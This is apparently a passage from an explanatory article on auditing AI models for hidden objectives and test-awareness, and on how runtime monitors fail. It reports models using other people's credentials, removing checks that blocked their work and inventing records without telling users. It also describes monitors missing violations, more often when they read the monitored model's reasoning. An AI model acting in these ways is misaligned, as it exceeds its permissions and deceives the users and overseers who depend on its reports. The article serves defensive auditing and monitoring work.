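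They conclude that claims of absence need evidence from inside the model, though they say that interpretability isn't mature enough to supply it alone. Their argument against behavioural tests also applies to many internal tests. If an auditor records activations only on prompts where the hidden objective is inactive, the two models' activations can be nearly the same. The matched models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained came close to this on ordinary chat prompts. So internal evidence has to come from other inputs, or from parts of the network that those prompts don't use.

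### What would strengthen the audit

The easiest way to improve the audit of 10,000 harmless prompts is to draw them from data closer to real use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. If the new model is an agent, another AI model simulates its tools' replies. This method covers a wider range of tasks than an invented scenario and is less likely to reveal the test, but inconsistent tool replies still can. Auditors should therefore report results separately for runs where the model shows signs of suspecting a test and runs where it doesn't.

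Random draws will still miss rare triggers, so the auditor also needs to search for the worst cases. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to alter a task, observe the model and try again. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An auditor who has an explanation of the model can also search for prompts where the explanation fails even though the model's answer looks fine. Such a prompt could expose a mechanism before it does any visible harm. The search can still miss a trigger if nearby prompts give no sign of it.

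The audit should also account for the parts of the network that were inactive on all 10,000 prompts. The auditor could list these parts, as Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition partly does, and look for what would activate each one. Comparing the model before and after a stage of training, as Seth and Sankarapu recommend, narrows the search to weights that changed.

Nanda suggests using internal directions to change whether the model believes it is in a test. In the tiny network, this means raising t above 1 by hand instead of looking for an input that does so. The auditor would have to know which direction represents the belief, and lowering it might not remove all of the model's suspicion. An unnatural setting could also activate a pathway that the model otherwise never uses, so a bad result would need further investigation before anyone treated it as proof of deception.

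If the audit misses something, somebody has to catch it while the model is in use, either by checking each input for signs that the model is responding for unusual internal reasons or by having another AI model monitor what it does. The auditor should also test the monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

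A monitor can miss more violations when it has more information. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the earlier model's actions, and 51% when it also read that model's full written reasoning. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, so a monitor from another developer might fail on different cases.
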